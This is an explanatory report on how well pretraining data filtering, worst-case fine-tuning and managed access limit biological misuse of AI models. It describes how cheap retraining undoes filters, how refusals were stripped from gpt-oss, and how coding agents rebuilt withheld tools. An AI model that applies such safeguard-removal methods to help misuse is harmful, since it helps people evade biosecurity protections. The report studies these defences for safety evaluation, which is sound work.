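*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of words common in sensitive biology papers. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, 8.4% of those in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder filter used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the nearly half that it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

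The researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the harder of their two formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall.

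O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge they had missed, using up to 10,000 rounds of further training on 305 million tokens of biology text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred rounds. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as the best alternatives in the study, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. Further training on harmless text also quickly broke those alternatives but did not affect the filtered models. This is an advantage because many honest users adapt open-weight models and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

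Co-author Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That claim now looks too strong. The 305 million tokens of further training were about one part in 1,800 of the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such round of retraining costs about $50 in computing, and that undoing the filter would cost less than $100.

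O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that anyone able to start retraining a model could continue for thousands more rounds at little extra cost, but that good training text might be much harder to get. The question set and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and they cover only fairly harmless material. Truly hazardous text might take rarer expertise to assemble. If so, the filter protects mostly because the data is scarce, and very little because computing is expensive.

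A more precise filter can remove individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

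The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach the model medicine later. The filter's resistance to retraining was more modest, at about ten times that of a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

### Protein models trained without viruses

AISI's October 2026 study, by Maiwald and colleagues, tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and few of the models have any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of other biological AI models.

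The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. They scored how well the models' predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 means the two rank the mutations identically.

| | Gain from smallest to largest model, viral proteins | Same gain, other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.196 | 0.232 |
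| Without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

The filtered models therefore got only about 36% of the benefit of greater size on viral proteins, and essentially all of it on other proteins. But a single family of viruses accounted for most of the effect, and in the largest model it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that these predictions had become worse. For the three smallest sizes, filtering made no significant difference to this task, though it did make the models worse at the simpler task of filling in missing parts of viral sequences.

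Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even in the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, from about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters to about $14 for one with 650 million. If cost rose in proportion to size, retraining a protein model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000, which would deter some individuals but would hardly deter a funded group.

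AISI describes filtering as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable". The low price excludes the work of finding suitable data. Maiwald and colleagues think this omission is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public, but the knowledge missing from the language models in *Deep Ignorance* may be harder to collect. The protein study also has limits. The researchers trained each model only once, and for less time than the design's original developers did. They measured how well the models predict features of viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert that measure into a level of danger.

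Other tests had similar results. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that further training could in some cases quickly restore what a filter had excluded, and that a filtered model may retain useful signals even without further training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* found in a small case study that someone with no expertise in biology could use a coding agent to undo a genome model's filter in a weekend.

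### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can also assume that users will remove the safeguards, and test how dangerous the model is without them. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an adversary who has technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but cannot build such a model from scratch. Acting as this adversary, they made a copy of gpt-oss that almost never refused, then trained copies to be as capable as possible at biology and at hacking.

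They compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. It did not beat o3 on any hacking test, and it completed none of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group reviewed this work and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field.

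Testing an altered copy of a model tells a developer far more than counting the original's refusals does. The original gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, while an altered copy scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

The comparison with other open-weight models is less reliable. OpenAI gave only gpt-oss the extra training, and DeepSeek R1 may come closer to gpt-oss, or surpass it, if someone trains it the same way. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have underestimated what gpt-oss can do, because they used simple tools and fairly small training sets. Attackers can keep improving both for as long as they like, and OpenAI can't recall the model.

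Comparing each release with the models already available can also miss a gradual rise in risk. If six developers in a row each publish a model three points more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have made the best available model 18 points more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

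OpenAI's study also tested partial filtering. The company had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After OpenAI removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini. This may be because a fact that appears eight times in the full data can still appear four times in half of it. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* were meant to remove the subject altogether.

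Z.ai has since endorsed worst-case testing. In November, about three months after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, staff of Z.ai and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI jointly published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which calls such testing a necessary step before an open release. They also argue that a developer should act on weaker signs of danger when it plans to publish the weights, because it will have few ways to correct a mistake. They expect misuse of altered frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing. The prices that Maiwald and colleagues found show how much lower that barrier is for small, specialised models.

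### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that a model can learn only from a small part of its training data. It seems to work poorly on general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

Much dangerous biology is of the first kind. For example, the result of a particular virus experiment appears in a few papers, and a model is unlikely to work it out from unrelated text. A developer can remove those papers and still have a model that writes well and knows most of biology.

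Attack skill has no such boundary, because finding a security flaw takes the same abilities as debugging. A model has to follow what a program does, notice a case the programmer overlooked and test whether it causes trouble. A filter thorough enough to prevent a model from learning these abilities would also make it a poor programmer that few people would want to use. Anthropic traced the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview to its general ability with code. A model can also practise attacks by trial and error, without any document that describes them.

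The gpt-oss experiment supports this view. Extra training on hacking puzzles barely improved the model's scores, and most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. A developer that fixed those faults to sell a better office assistant would probably also have improved the model's hacking.

A newer method might allow developers to separate cybersecurity knowledge too. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small removable module to a model for each sensitive subject and direct most of what the model learns about that subject into it. They built a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Removing each module worked about as well as training a separate model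 on data without that subject.

But the cybersecurity material consisted of research papers, and the test measured how well the model could predict such papers. A model that does worse on this test may still be able to attack a computer. The researchers also tested the removals only against a limited adversary with about half a million tokens of retraining data, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much.

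### Knowledge that comes from outside the model

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when each question came with the relevant summary. Adding one of the methods that suppress knowledge after training prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

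O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model. That is true of someone who can understand the document, but a novice often can't, and explaining difficult papers is one of the things language models do best. The reply will also weaken as models get better at finding documents on their own. Filtering probably protects most where the information is hard to find by searching.

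Filtering also withholds knowledge from people with good reasons to want it. A protein model that predicts viral mutations badly is less useful for designing vaccines. Narrower filters can limit the harm to research. In the protein study's second-largest models, removing every viral protein and its close relatives excluded 42 times as much data as removing only those from viruses that infect humans, but it reduced skill on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much. The narrow filter would spare researchers who study the viruses of plants or bacteria, but not those who work on human disease.

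Modules offer those researchers more, because a developer could publish a model without its virology module and let approved laboratories use the complete version. One training run would produce both. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for closed models, in which trusted users get a filtered model connected to a library of sensitive documents. In either arrangement, the developer has to keep the sensitive part on machines it controls, so the public gets only the restricted model.

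Filtering knowledge out of a model, like other guardrails, does little to prevent misuse once people can download an equally capable unfiltered model. Honest researchers who need the missing knowledge will also choose the unfiltered model.

### Whether a coding agent can rebuild a withheld tool

Some developers of specialised biological tools do not publish them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) lists restricted access, licences and programmes for trusted users among the ways developers reduce misuse. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a way to screen requests to a protein design tool, which a provider can enforce if it hosts the tool itself. These arrangements, known as managed access, all depend on outsiders being unable to build an equivalent tool.

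AISI and SecureBio tested that assumption in October 2026. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four AI models to rebuild three published tools. Each model worked as a coding agent, writing and running programs by itself, with 12 hours, one modest graphics chip and no internet access. It received the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. Each model made three attempts at each combination of tool and text, for 72 attempts in all.

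The researchers scored each copy's result on one chosen measure as a percentage of the original tool's result. The table covers only attempts with the full paper, except for the costs, which are averaged over all attempts.

| Tool | Average score, by agent | Best attempt | Average cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule design, the simplest | 99% to 101% | 101% | $12.73 |
| Protein sequence design | 77% to 110% | 113% | $19.22 |
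| Protein structure generation, the most complex | no clear success | no clear success | $31.24 |

A score above 100% means that the copy outperformed the original on the one measure the agent was told to maximise, so the copy isn't necessarily a better tool.

On the most complex tool, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match the original almost exactly, but only because its program looked up known protein structures instead of generating new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% once, but its structures were unusually uniform and may have been easier to score well on. The failures don't show that the tool is beyond these agents, because the original developers' code also scored zero when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours.

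Memory may explain some of the successes. The code for the protein sequence tool has been public for years, and an automated check found possible signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts. The molecule design tool is a fairer test of managed access because its developer never released the code, and the check flagged only three of 24 attempts. But the measure for that tool was whether the molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would do anything useful, and all four agents scored close to the maximum.

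Publishing less about a tool seems to give limited protection. On protein sequence design, the agents averaged 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper. For the molecule tool, having the full paper made almost no difference. Refusals also gave little protection. Claude Fable 5 refused to take part, but four other agents agreed, including the open-weight model Kimi K3, which averaged 92% on protein sequence design with the full paper.

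The researchers did give every agent training data that had already been collected, which a real imitator might lack. The developer of a withheld tool trained on public data should expect that someone with a coding agent and a few tens of dollars may be able to copy at least its simpler functions. The experiment provides much less evidence about how easily an outsider could rebuild a tool trained on private data.

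Both of AISI's studies therefore point towards controlling sensitive data as well as models. The protein study gives some reason to think this could work, because models trained without a family of viruses learned little about that family from the others. However, further training on data the filter had allowed closed 63% of the largest filtered model's original gap in predicting viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same training still stayed ahead. Controls would also have to focus on data that laboratories have yet to publish, since anyone can already download most known viral sequences.
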